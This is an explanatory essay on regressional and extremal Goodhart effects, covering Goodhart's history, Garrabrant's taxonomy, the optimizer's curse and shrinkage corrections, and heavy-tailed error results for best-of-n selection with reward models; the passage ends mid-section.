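# Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects, and whether staying within the training distribution avoids them

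## What is Goodhart's law, and in what ways can a proxy fail?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist and adviser to the Bank of England, who presented the idea at a conference on monetary economics in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the next year and lists one of his two contributions as the law's first appearance.

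In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so each steered by a monetary aggregate (some total of cash and bank deposits), choosing the one whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would have weakened them somewhat in any case, but he found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns came in the very aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. Britain had changed its system of monetary control in 1971, and in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of the Sydney paper, Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

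Goodhart's formulation was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited evidence for it. Keith Hoskin extended it to accountability in general in 1996, and a year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, gave it the form that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000), who traces this history, also repeats the usual explanation of the monetary case, that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. When a central bank clamps down on one kind of money, business therefore moves into another. This failure happens because people react to the target, but a proxy can also fail when nobody reacts, as in regressional and extremal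 Goodhart effects.

### Goal, proxy and error

Suppose someone wants a good dinner and chooses the restaurant by its average rating online. The goal, V, is what the diner wants but usually cannot observe when choosing, such as the number of stars they would give the meal after eating it. The proxy, U, is what the diner optimizes instead, which here is the average rating. The error is X = U − V. If a restaurant with 4.8 stars serves a meal that this diner would give 4.1, the error is 0.7. An underrated restaurant has a negative error.

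The training distribution is the distribution of cases on which someone fitted the proxy or found that it correlates with the goal. For the diner, it consists of the neighbourhood restaurants where the ratings have proved trustworthy. The base distribution is the distribution of outcomes before any optimization. For the diner, it consists of the restaurants they would end up in by walking into the nearest one. The two distributions are nearly the same at home but may differ on holiday, because the diner learned to trust ratings at home and the new city has quite different restaurants.

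Optimization pressure is how strongly the choice favors a high proxy value. The simplest way to apply it in measured amounts is best-of-n, which means drawing n candidates from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest proxy value. With n = 1 there is no optimization. With n = 5 the diner compares five restaurants and probably eats better. With n = 5,000 the diner gets the highest-rated restaurant in the city, whose rating may well rest on only four reviews.

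The same terms apply to training AI systems. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that the company wants its language models to give helpful and accurate answers, but people have to check answers carefully to judge either quality, so it trains another model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. The reward model is the proxy. The base distribution is what the language model writes before any optimization, and best-of-n means sampling n answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest.

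### Four mechanisms, with basketball players

In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the alignment of advanced AI, argued that the name "Goodhart's law" covers at least four mechanisms. A few months later MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced a more formal treatment, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). It describes a regulator, meaning whoever does the optimizing, who faces a system with many possible states. The regulator cares about V but sees only U, and so permits only the states in which U is at least some threshold c. Raising c increases the optimization pressure, much like raising n. In this basic setting the regulator only selects among states and doesn't change how they come about, but selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures.

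Basketball illustrates each mechanism. The goal is a player's ability, and the proxy is the ability predicted from height alone.

Regressional Goodhart means that selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. Suppose the proxy U equals the goal V plus normally distributed noise X. A candidate with a very high U probably has a high V and probably also a high X, so V tends to be lower than U suggests. For example, a random man in his twenties who is seven feet (2.13 m) tall would probably be pretty good at basketball but not good enough for the NBA, while a man of 1.91 m has won the league's award for most valuable player. Height helps, but it leaves out most of what else makes a player good, so a scout who selects on height alone finds men who are tall but mostly unremarkable in those other respects. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as the most fundamental of the four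 Goodhart effects and as unavoidable, since any inexact measure must diverge from the goal in the tail. It is also the mildest, because the tallest candidate is still the best bet if height is all one knows.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy leads to unusual cases where its former relation to the goal no longer holds, either because the fitted relation was too simple or because a different process takes over. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 m, is an example. Based on a line fitted to ordinary basketball players, he would have been exceptionally good. But his height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk, had little feeling in his legs and feet, and died at 22. Because hardly anyone is as tall as Wadlow, height and ability can correlate strongly across the population even if every person of 2.72 m is unable to play.

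In causal Goodhart, the regulator intervenes to raise the proxy instead of selecting among existing cases. For example, a college coach in the early 1900s who hears that tall players are better might give everyone high-heeled shoes. This would raise the players' measured height without improving the team, since they would run more slowly and hurt their feet. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an intervention can fail in this way by acting on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, on a link between them, or directly on the measure, as when a teacher changes the grades. They add that this can happen even if the regulator understood the system correctly beforehand. Someone with an accurate model of wind speeds can build so many windmills that the model no longer applies. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem disappears when one only picks cases that already have a high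 proxy value, as a coach does by recruiting tall players.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goal. NBA hopefuls know that scouts like height, and many exaggerate theirs. One Stanford player told the college's press officer that he wanted to be seven feet, and he continued to be listed at that height. In the formal version, the other party exploits the regressional effect. Let its goal be W, initially unrelated to the regulator's error X. Knowing that the regulator will select on the proxy U, the other party first filters the candidates so that a high X tends to come with a high W. When the regulator then selects for high U, it also selects for high X, as in the regressional case, and therefore for high W. Incentives can produce a similar result, as in the (possibly legendary) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.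 Garrabrant thinks the adversarial mechanism is the main one behind Goodhart's original law, which fits the example of the banks and their new assets.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* tries to classify the case of a person who gains power and finds that others agree with them more. This looks adversarial if people flatter on purpose, but it felt to the writer more like the regressional kind if agreement merely rises with status, without any scheming. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the mechanisms often occur together, and that their categories do not match what Goodhart and his contemporaries were discussing.

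### Disputes over the classification

Some critics doubt that regressional error should be called Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* discusses the basketball example, in which a seven-footer is on average better than a man of 1.91 m, but picking by height will not find the best player. The critic argues that height was an imperfect guide to begin with and is no worse a guide among the tall, so no measure has ceased to be good in Strathern's sense and no regularity has collapsed in Goodhart's. (The correlation coefficient does usually drop when one looks only at tall people, but the critic doubts that Garrabrant had this in mind.) The critic finds it unsurprising that people who cannot measure a thing perfectly will not optimize it perfectly, and would keep the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable. A commenter on the post *Goodhart's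 Law in Reinforcement Learning* made a similar objection to a result that assumed a limit on how far the proxy could differ from the true goal. For this commenter, Goodhart's law concerns proxies whose approximation "just completely breaks down in some regimes", and a proxy that stays roughly right everywhere is a different problem.

The critic's argument seems correct as a reading of Goodhart, since regression to the mean is not what happened to the money supply. It is a weaker reason for leaving the regressional effect out of an account of how proxies fail. It depends on the assumption that more of the proxy always means more of the goal on average, and noise alone can break that assumption if very large errors are common enough. The critic also concedes that people tend to underestimate how far even highly correlated quantities diverge at their highest values. Manheim replied to the post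 mainly by pointing to the later paper, which ties the regressional kind more closely to this divergence. He largely agreed with a further complaint that "adversarial" is too broad a category. He has since argued that every failure involving several parties is one of the single-party failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

A reader of Garrabrant's original post suggested that the extremal kind is just a special case of the regressional. Garrabrant answered that it is not, although the regressional effect is always present too. The difference shows up in a plot with the proxy U on the horizontal axis and the goal V on the vertical, where both are normally distributed and positively correlated. The points form a rough ellipse that tilts upward. The rightmost point is usually not the highest, which is the regressional effect, but points further to the right are still higher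 on average. This changes if no point can lie outside a large circle of radius r around the center, so that U² + V² < r². As n grows, best-of-n at first finds points that are better on both axes. With an enormous n, it eventually finds a point at the far right edge of the circle, where U is close to r and the boundary forces V close to zero, despite the correlation. The harder search has then undone gains in V that a gentler search had already made, whereas without the circle it would only gain less than the proxy suggested.

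Another commenter objected that extrapolating beyond one's data is an ordinary mistake and should not count as Goodhart's law. The example was sugar, which humans evolved to like when it was scarce and a sign of good food, and later learned to produce without limit. Garrabrant agreed that not every mismatch between old data and new circumstances qualifies. It counts as extremal Goodhart when the circumstances are new because someone's optimization has made the proxy large, but not when the world has changed for unrelated reasons.

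A more thorough revision came in 2025 from the research group Convergence Analysis. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, in which Mateusz writes up a colleague's ideas, treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about a causal diagram that links an intervention, the target it is meant to improve and the measurement of that target. The agent may be wrong about the structure (what causes what), a function (how much one variable changes another) or the randomness (how the chance components are distributed). Each mistake can arise during learning, from later changes in the world, or from the agent's own intervention. All four of Garrabrant's types fit this scheme. Extremal Goodhart is a special case of an error about a function, causal Goodhart is an error about structure, and adversarial Goodhart is a case of an environment that differs from the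 one the agent learned in. Regressional Goodhart arises when the intervention affects the measurement directly as well as through the target.

The two classifications differ on what counts as a failure. Mateusz counts a failure only if the result disappoints and the agent, on learning why, sees that it should have acted differently. A scout who knows that height exaggerates ability, expects a decent player and gets one has not failed by that standard. Mateusz therefore treats simple additive noise as mild, since it leaves the best choice unchanged. By Garrabrant's definition, the same scout has experienced the full regressional effect. Mateusz's scheme is better for diagnosing what an agent got wrong, but Garrabrant's is more useful for asking how hard one can safely optimize a proxy, because it separates the shortfall that accompanies any selection from the breakdown that occurs at the extremes.

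### The proposal to stay among known cases

Garrabrant's remedy for the extremal effect was to choose an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it leads into a domain drastically different from the one where people learned the proxy. A stricter rule would allow the optimizer only to interpolate among cases like those in the training distribution. A scout following this rule would consider only players of heights already common in the league and would not consider Wadlow, so extremal failure seems impossible almost by definition.

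Arguably, staying within the training distribution should also reduce regressional error. As *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* explains, when many options compete, one with wide error bars is more likely to win through overestimation alone than one with narrow error bars. Familiar options tend to have narrow error bars because there is plenty of data on them, so an optimizer that stays among them would have little error to select for. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, hold that no inexact measure can avoid the regressional effect. The proposal to be tested is the strong claim that an optimizer escapes both effects if it interpolates among known cases.

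## Why does choosing by an imperfect measure overstate what you get?

Regressional Goodhart arises even when every candidate is familiar and the proxy is right on average. *How much do you believe your results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which a team has run randomized trials on two thousand possible programmes and wants to fund the best one. The goal V is a programme's true quality, and the proxy U is its trial result. The trials are unbiased, so the results of many repeats would average out to the programme's true quality. But each trial is small, so its result contains an error X, and U = V + X. Let V and X be independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so that a programme of average quality has V = 0.

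### Deriving the shortfall

What quality should the team expect from a programme with result u? Take the quantity V − kU and choose the number k that makes it uncorrelated with U. Since V and X are independent, the covariance of V with U is just Var(V), while the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(X). The covariance of V − kU with U is therefore Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero when

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

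For normal variables, being uncorrelated implies being independent. Learning U therefore reveals nothing about V − kU, whose average remains zero, and so

E[V | U = u] = k·u = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The rest of the result, (1 − k)u, is the expected error, and it grows in proportion to u. The factor k is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the goal, and statisticians call it the proxy's reliability. If programmes have an average quality of μ instead of zero, the expected quality is μ + k(u − μ). A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* points out that k is also the square of the correlation between proxy and goal.

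In the example both variances are 1, so k is one half, and a programme with a result of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. Suppose the team picks the programme with the highest result out of 1,000. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The results have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41 and the winning result is near 4.6. On average half of that is error, so the winner's quality is near 2.3. The highest quality among the thousand programmes is about 3.2, and the team probably did not pick that programme.

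The same calculation for other values of n gives these averages:

| Candidates (n) | Winner's proxy U | Winner's goal V | Best V on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In this example, harder selection always yields more of the goal, but it adds just as much error. With n = 1,000, the team's forecast is 2.3 too high, and the programme it chooses is about 0.9 worse than the best one available.

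Unbiased trials can still disappoint on average, because "unbiased" means only that programmes of quality v have results that average v, or E[U | V = v] = v. The team knows the result and not the quality, so it needs E[V | U = u], the average quality of programmes with result u. Programmes of quality 4.6 are extremely rare, so a result of 4.6 is much more likely to come from a good programme with good luck than from a superb one with ordinary luck.

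Normal distributions make the size of the disappointment easy to calculate, but they do not cause it. Let a be the option with the highest proxy and b the option that is truly best. a's proxy is at least as high as b's proxy, which on average equals b's true value, which is at least as high as a's true value. So the winner's proxy is on average at least as high as its true value. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), the gap vanishes only if the choice is certain to be right. The post also uses this mechanism to explain slow checkout lanes and second dates that are less exciting than the first.

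### The same effect under other names

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the team repeated the winner's trial, the second result would probably be near 2.3, and the programme would seem to have got worse even though it hadn't changed.

"The tails come apart" describes the same fact in terms of rankings. The top 1% of programmes by quality have an average quality of 2.7, but the top 1% by trial result have an average quality of 1.9. The two groups overlap less than you might guess from a correlation of 0.71.

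In auctions, this effect is called the winner's curse. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, gives the example of an item worth $10 to every bidder. Each bids $10 plus some normally distributed noise, so each bid is unbiased, but the highest bidder has probably bid too much. With ten bidders and a standard deviation of $2, the winning bid averages about $13. For building contracts, the lowest bid wins, so the winning firm has probably underestimated its costs.

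The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced the term "optimizer's curse" in 2006 for the general case of choosing the option with the highest estimated value. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and an analyst's estimates of them are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. Since the true values do not vary, Var(V) and k are both zero, and the winning estimate is entirely error. With 30 such options, the highest estimate would be about 2, as Muehlhauser (2011) notes in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

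The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler's original figures suggested. A reader found an error in their simulation, and *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) gives the new figures. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, where the original paper had 0.22. At two standard deviations, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21. Some disappointment remains because luck often plays a part even when the analyst picks the best option.

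The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues independently found the same bias in decision trees, in a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's. A planner will face one of several situations and in each will choose whichever of two options has the higher estimated payoff. If the planner values the whole plan by averaging the estimates for the chosen options, the result is systematically too high. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast and does not mean that the optimizer makes bad decisions. This is correct when the estimates are all equally reliable, but when they are not, the decisions can be bad too.

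### When the highest score is the wrong choice

If every option has the same prior mean and the same error variance, k is the same for all of them. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change their order, so the option with the highest proxy also has the highest expected goal. The team should fund the programme with a result of 4.6, but it should plan for a quality of 2.3. (This relies on normal errors. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, show that prolonged selection can lower average skill if luck has a long enough tail.)

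When options have unequal errors, ranking them by expected value can give a different order from ranking them by score. If Var(V) = 1, an option that scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 1 has k = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and an expected value of 1.5. An option that scores 6 with an error standard deviation of 3 has k = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and an expected value of 0.6. The second option is the worse choice despite scoring twice as high, and it would need a score of 15 to match the first.

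A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents and a number showing how noisy that estimate is. One box holds 50 coins, and its label is exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but the commenter made their labels by adding the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die to the true count. Those labels ranged from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box labeled 60 gets 45 coins, fewer than the box labeled 50 holds.

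Arbital describes a harsher case, with five actions worth $10 each and five that each lose $20. The estimates have a standard deviation of $2 for the good actions and $100 for the bad ones. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose a bad action about nine times in ten, because one moderate overestimate among the five bad actions is enough to put it on top.

More competition makes this worse. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) summarizes a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March in which firms compete to have the highest performance in their industry. Each firm draws its performance from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean. Weak firms then have a reason to take excessive risks, because a gamble is their only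 way to finish first.

When some estimates are noisier than others, considering more options can also make the result worse. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer’s curse* simulates a trader who must decide when to sell some stock. A computer picks random moments in the coming month and forecasts the profit at each, and the trader sells at the moment with the highest forecast. When the forecasts are exact, the average profit rises with the number of forecasts. The simulation then adds normally distributed noise to the forecasts, with more noise for later moments. The highest forecast now often comes from late in the month, where the noise is greatest, and requesting more forecasts lowers the average profit. With enough forecasts, the trader does worse than by selling at a random time.

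Restricting an optimizer to familiar cases therefore improves its choice if those cases have smaller errors, but it does not bring k to 1. The thousand programmes in the first example were all equally familiar, and the winner still delivered only half of what its result indicated.

### Why top performers may not be the best

A scout or an investor often sees scores without knowing how reliable each one is, and then a higher score can imply a lower expected value. Suppose half of all options have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and half have errors with a standard deviation of 3, Var(V) = 1 in both halves, and the chooser sees only U. An option that scores 2.6 has an expected value of about 0.64. An option that scores 4.5 has an expected value of only about 0.52, because 96% of the options with that score belong to the half with larger errors.

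Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a well-known result of this kind in 2012, in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. In one of their models, simulated people with different levels of skill go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next more likely, as when a hit record gets its singer more airtime. Without this feedback, the number of successes rises steadily with skill. With strong feedback, the people with the most successes are on average less skilled than those with somewhat fewer.

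*Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post that reviews this work, explains why. Very skilled people are rare, and they succeed most of the time anyway, so feedback can add little to their records. Moderately skilled people are much more common, and those with a lucky start outnumber the very skilled at the top. A second model, with plain noise in place of feedback, gives similar results. Liu and Tsay add that in the 2012 model, the strength of the feedback varies more than skill does. An extreme record is therefore mainly a sign of strong feedback. Denrell gives the same explanation on his website.

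The pattern seems to occur in pop music. Liu and Tsay describe an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard charts between 1980 and 2008. When an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single, so a record label would do better to sign them. Liu and Tsay's example of an unrepeatable success is the Korean singer PSY, whose *Gangnam Style* spread around the world by word of mouth.

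The evidence from earnings is weaker. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared Swedish men's scores on the cognitive test for military service with their earnings around the age of 40. Average ability rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000), then levelled off, with a slight decline at the very top. This is a good reason not to infer exceptional intelligence from an exceptional salary, but the pattern is mostly a plateau rather than a reversal. The test did not measure motivation, social skills or creativity, which may well continue to rise with earnings.

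### Corrections for the forecast and for the choice

The most direct correction is to replace each score u with the expected true value given that score, μ + k(u − μ), which shrinks it toward the prior mean μ. Smith and Winkler recommend doing this with a prior distribution for the true values and an explicit model of the errors. When all errors are alike, shrinkage corrects only the forecast, so the team funds the same programme but expects 2.3 from it instead of 4.6. When the errors differ and the team knows by how much, shrinkage also improves the choice, because it shrinks noisy scores more than precise ones. In the comparison above, it moves the option that scored 3 ahead of the one that scored 6.

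The team can also correct its forecast without a prior by using a second proxy whose error is independent of the first proxy's. It picks the winner by the first trial, then runs a new trial of that programme alone. Because the new error did not affect the selection, it averages zero, and the new result averages 2.3, the winner's true quality. The team still picks the same programme. If it instead runs both trials on all 1,000 programmes and picks the highest average, the error variance falls to one half and the winner's quality rises to about 2.6. But the winning average is about 4.0, which is again too high because the second trial's errors also affected the selection. Machine-learning researchers keep a separate test set for the same reason, and it no longer gives an unbiased estimate once they use it to choose between models.

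A better proxy improves both the forecast and the choice. If the team makes its trials large enough to halve the standard deviation of the error, Var(X) falls to 0.25 and k rises to 0.8. The best of 1,000 programmes then has a result of about 3.6 and a quality of about 2.9. To reach the same quality with the original trials, the team would have to test nearly 30,000 programmes.

Larger trials cost money, but the team need not enlarge all of them. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggests putting the most effort into checking the options that look best, then penalizing any remaining uncertainty in the final choice. The first step amounts to improving the proxy only where that could change the decision. The penalty goes beyond shrinkage, which ranks options by their expected value rather than by a cautious lower estimate.

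### Can the correction be trusted?

Shrinkage requires a prior and a model of the errors, and both are estimates. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates, and that picking the highest of those may bring back the same problem. Another reader could not see which prior to use.

The first objection fails if the prior and the error model are right. In that case, each option's adjusted estimate is its average true value given all the scores the chooser has seen. The choice depends only on those scores, so choosing the highest adjusted estimate adds no new bias. Smith and Winkler make the same point, calling "proper conditioning" the key issue. The raw scores are unbiased given the true values, which nobody knows when choosing, whereas the adjusted estimates are unbiased given the scores.

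A mistake about the error model does more harm than a mistake about the prior. Suppose the team in the first example believes that Var(V) is 4 when it is really 1. It will use k = 0.8 and expect 3.7 from a winner that delivers 2.3, but it will fund the same programme as it would with the right prior. Even in the comparison between scores of 3 and 6, where the errors differ, the order changes only if the chooser believes that Var(V) is above 7. But if the chooser believes that the option with a score of 6 has an error standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, that option gets an adjusted value of 3 instead of 0.6 and wins.

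Such mistakes do not average out over many options, because the options whose errors are underestimated are the most likely to be chosen. Arbital makes this argument against the Bayesian remedy, which assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of the variances. If either has a large flaw somewhere, a search over a very wide space of options will probably find it. The optimizer's curse would then reappear in the errors of the correction.

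Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, once wrote that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) he withdrew the claim and concluded that Bayesian reasoning does not fully defeat even this mild form. *AISC team report*, by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, agrees with the Bayesian view in principle: an agent would avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allowed if it captured all the available information about its goals in an ideal belief distribution and maximized expected value over it. But the group considers this impractical because good priors are hard to specify and the calculations are too demanding. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Optimizer's curse* had similar doubts and considered offering a bounty for a practical solution.

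One reply to these critics is that leaving the scores alone also assumes a prior. Taking every score at face value means setting k = 1 for every option, which amounts to a prior with infinite variance. Hardly anyone believes that programmes of quality 1,000 are as common as programmes of quality 1, so even a rough prior is probably an improvement. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* adds that the adjustment matters only when the noise is about as large as the true differences between options. If the best programme is ten standard deviations better than the average one, ordinary errors will hardly affect the decision.

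There is also some evidence that an imperfect model can be good enough. In the simulation of the stock trader, *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* replaced the rule of picking the highest forecast with a Bayesian one. The trader now assumes that profit follows a smooth curve with a single peak, is sceptical of very high peaks, and revises these beliefs after each forecast. None of the curves the trader considered matched the true one exactly, but the average profit once again rose steadily with the number of forecasts. This is a single toy problem in which the trader's assumptions had roughly the right shape, so it is weak evidence that an imperfect model is good enough for very wide searches, where one badly misjudged option may be enough to spoil the result.

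If there are many comparable options, the prior can be estimated from data. Gelman and his colleagues used hierarchical Bayesian inference, which estimates the spread of the true values from the same data as the values themselves. The team with the trials can estimate that spread by subtraction. Its results have a variance of 2, and the size of the trials implies an error variance of 1, so the true qualities must have a variance of 1. The team can also use records of how past programmes turned out. If the true effects of programmes with results above 4 have usually been half the measured ones, it can halve the next such result without knowing why.

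Both methods need past cases that resemble the new one. The *AISC team report* observes that the best actions usually lie away from the regions where the designers have plenty of data about the true value. An agent that looks for such actions has to rely on its prior beliefs about how reliable the proxy is, and it has few outcomes to check them against.

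## When does harder selection stop helping although the error is only noise?

When the team chose among its thousand programmes, a higher trial result always meant a better programme on average because the errors were normally distributed. Suppose instead that a few trials contain a clerical mistake that can add almost any amount to the result, whatever the programme's quality. A team that picks the best of ten programmes will rarely encounter such a mistake, but if it picks the best of a million, it will probably choose an ordinary programme with a very large mistake in its result.

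### Light and heavy tails

The two cases differ in the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how fast the probability P(X > x) shrinks as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which a tail is heavy if e^(rx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every r > 0. Such a tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Other tails are light. Normal, exponential and bounded distributions have light tails, while log-normal distributions and power laws have heavy ones.

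How hard it is to get one more unit depends on the distribution. In a standard normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the draws above 4 also exceed 5, and each further unit is harder to get than the last. In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the difficulty is constant, since 37% of the draws above any level exceed it by more than 1. In a power law with P(X > x) = 1/x³, the difficulty falls as the level rises, with about half of the draws above 4 exceeding 5 and 93% of the draws above 40 exceeding 41.

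### How a large total divides between goal and error

A high proxy value requires a large sum V + X, and many pairs (V, X) give the same sum. Selection mostly finds the most probable of these pairs. Suppose V and X are independent standard normal variables. The probability density of a pair is then proportional to exp(−(v² + x²)/2). For a sum of 10, an even split of 5 and 5 gives v² + x² = 50, while a split of 10 and 0 gives 100. The even split is therefore e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times as probable. Options with very high proxy values thus have substantial amounts of both goal and error, as in the previous section, where each made up half of the proxy value.

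*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the forum post from which the paper grew, compares the normal case with densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), which have heavy tails. A split of a given total between goal and error is now more probable when √v + √x is smaller. For a total of 100, an even split gives 14.1 and a split of 100 and 0 gives 10, so the uneven split is about 60 times as probable. A typical high score therefore comes almost entirely from the goal or almost entirely from the error. In a plot of X against V, the curves of equal probability bulge outward in the normal case and bend inward in the heavy-tailed one. The boundary between these shapes is the exponential distribution, for which every split of a given total is equally probable.

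If V and X have identical heavy tails, a high score is equally likely to come from either, so picking a high scorer is still reasonable. But a small advantage for the error becomes overwhelming at high thresholds. If V has the same shape as X but half the spread, X exceeds 100 about 46 times as often as V does, and 1,000 about 350,000 times as often. As the threshold rises, nearly every option that passes does so through error alone.

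### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues mainly study KL penalties, which keep a trained model close to its base distribution but can also fail when the error is heavy-tailed. They also study plain selection of options with U ≥ t as the threshold t rises without limit.

They prove two results for independent V and X. Catastrophic Goodhart occurs, meaning that E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V], the average without any selection, under these conditions:

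- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

By contrast, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit as t increases if V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and if P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal errors.

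Both results follow from how selection changes the mix of options. An option of quality v passes the threshold t if its error X is at least t − v, so selection multiplies the share of such options by a factor proportional to P(X ≥ t − v). Under the power law P(X > x) = 1/x³ with a threshold of 100, a programme of quality 3 passes only about 10% more often than a programme of quality 0. At a threshold of 1,000, it passes only about 1% more often, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. With standard normal errors and a threshold of only 10, the programme of quality 3 passes more than a hundred billion times as often as the programme of quality 0.

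The remaining way to pass is to have a V close to t. Even a few such options would raise the average V a great deal, so the theorem requires V's tail to be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. If V's tail is instead heavier by that margin, selection finds options whose scores come almost entirely from V, and the average error returns to its value before selection.

The exponential error falls between the two results. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies it with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the threshold t exceeds 1, P(X ≥ t − v) for an exponential error with rate λ is proportional to e^(λv) whatever the value of t, so raising t further does not change the distribution of the goal among the selected cases. If the error averages 0.2, the average goal value rises from 0.5 to about 0.81 and stays there while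 the proxy continues to rise.

The theorems describe limits, so it matters how much selection it takes to approach them. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n from 1 to 65,536, giving the goal twice the standard deviation of the error in most runs. With normal errors, V rose steadily. They also tested log-normal errors and errors from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails. With these, V rose at first, then began to fall at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations. In the sixth, it peaked only near the end of the range. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, V never rose much above zero. An error that looks minor in ordinary samples can therefore make further selection lower V at values of n that are easy to reach.

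*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds how much best-of-n can inflate a proxy whose tail is no heavier than exp(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, up to a scale factor. This condition allows many heavy tails, though not power laws. Under it, best-of-n can raise the average proxy only to the order of (log n)^(1/θ), and the paper concludes that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But the goal can still return to its starting value. This happens when independent errors have tails like exp(−√x) and the goal's tail is light.

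### Is "catastrophic" the right word?

If the error is independent of the goal, selection cannot lower the average goal value V below what it would be with no selection. For any fixed error x, requiring U ≥ t means requiring V ≥ t − x, and discarding the lowest values of V cannot lower its average. This holds for every x, so it also holds when the error varies.

One reader therefore objected that the word "catastrophic" suggests the opposite of the result, which only leaves everyone where they started. An AI company might take the theorem as proof that optimizing a flawed measure does no harm. The reply was that the word echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. Another response was that the starting point may itself be harmful. If a language model behaved badly before training, returning to the base distribution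 means the training achieved nothing.

The objection seems right about the ordinary meaning of the word. Still, someone who continues past the best n loses the real gain they would have had by stopping there, so the result does describe a loss compared with moderate selection.

### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep the fraction α of options with the highest proxy values and ask how U and V correlate within that group as α shrinks. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation falls to about zero and a strong one if it becomes negative.

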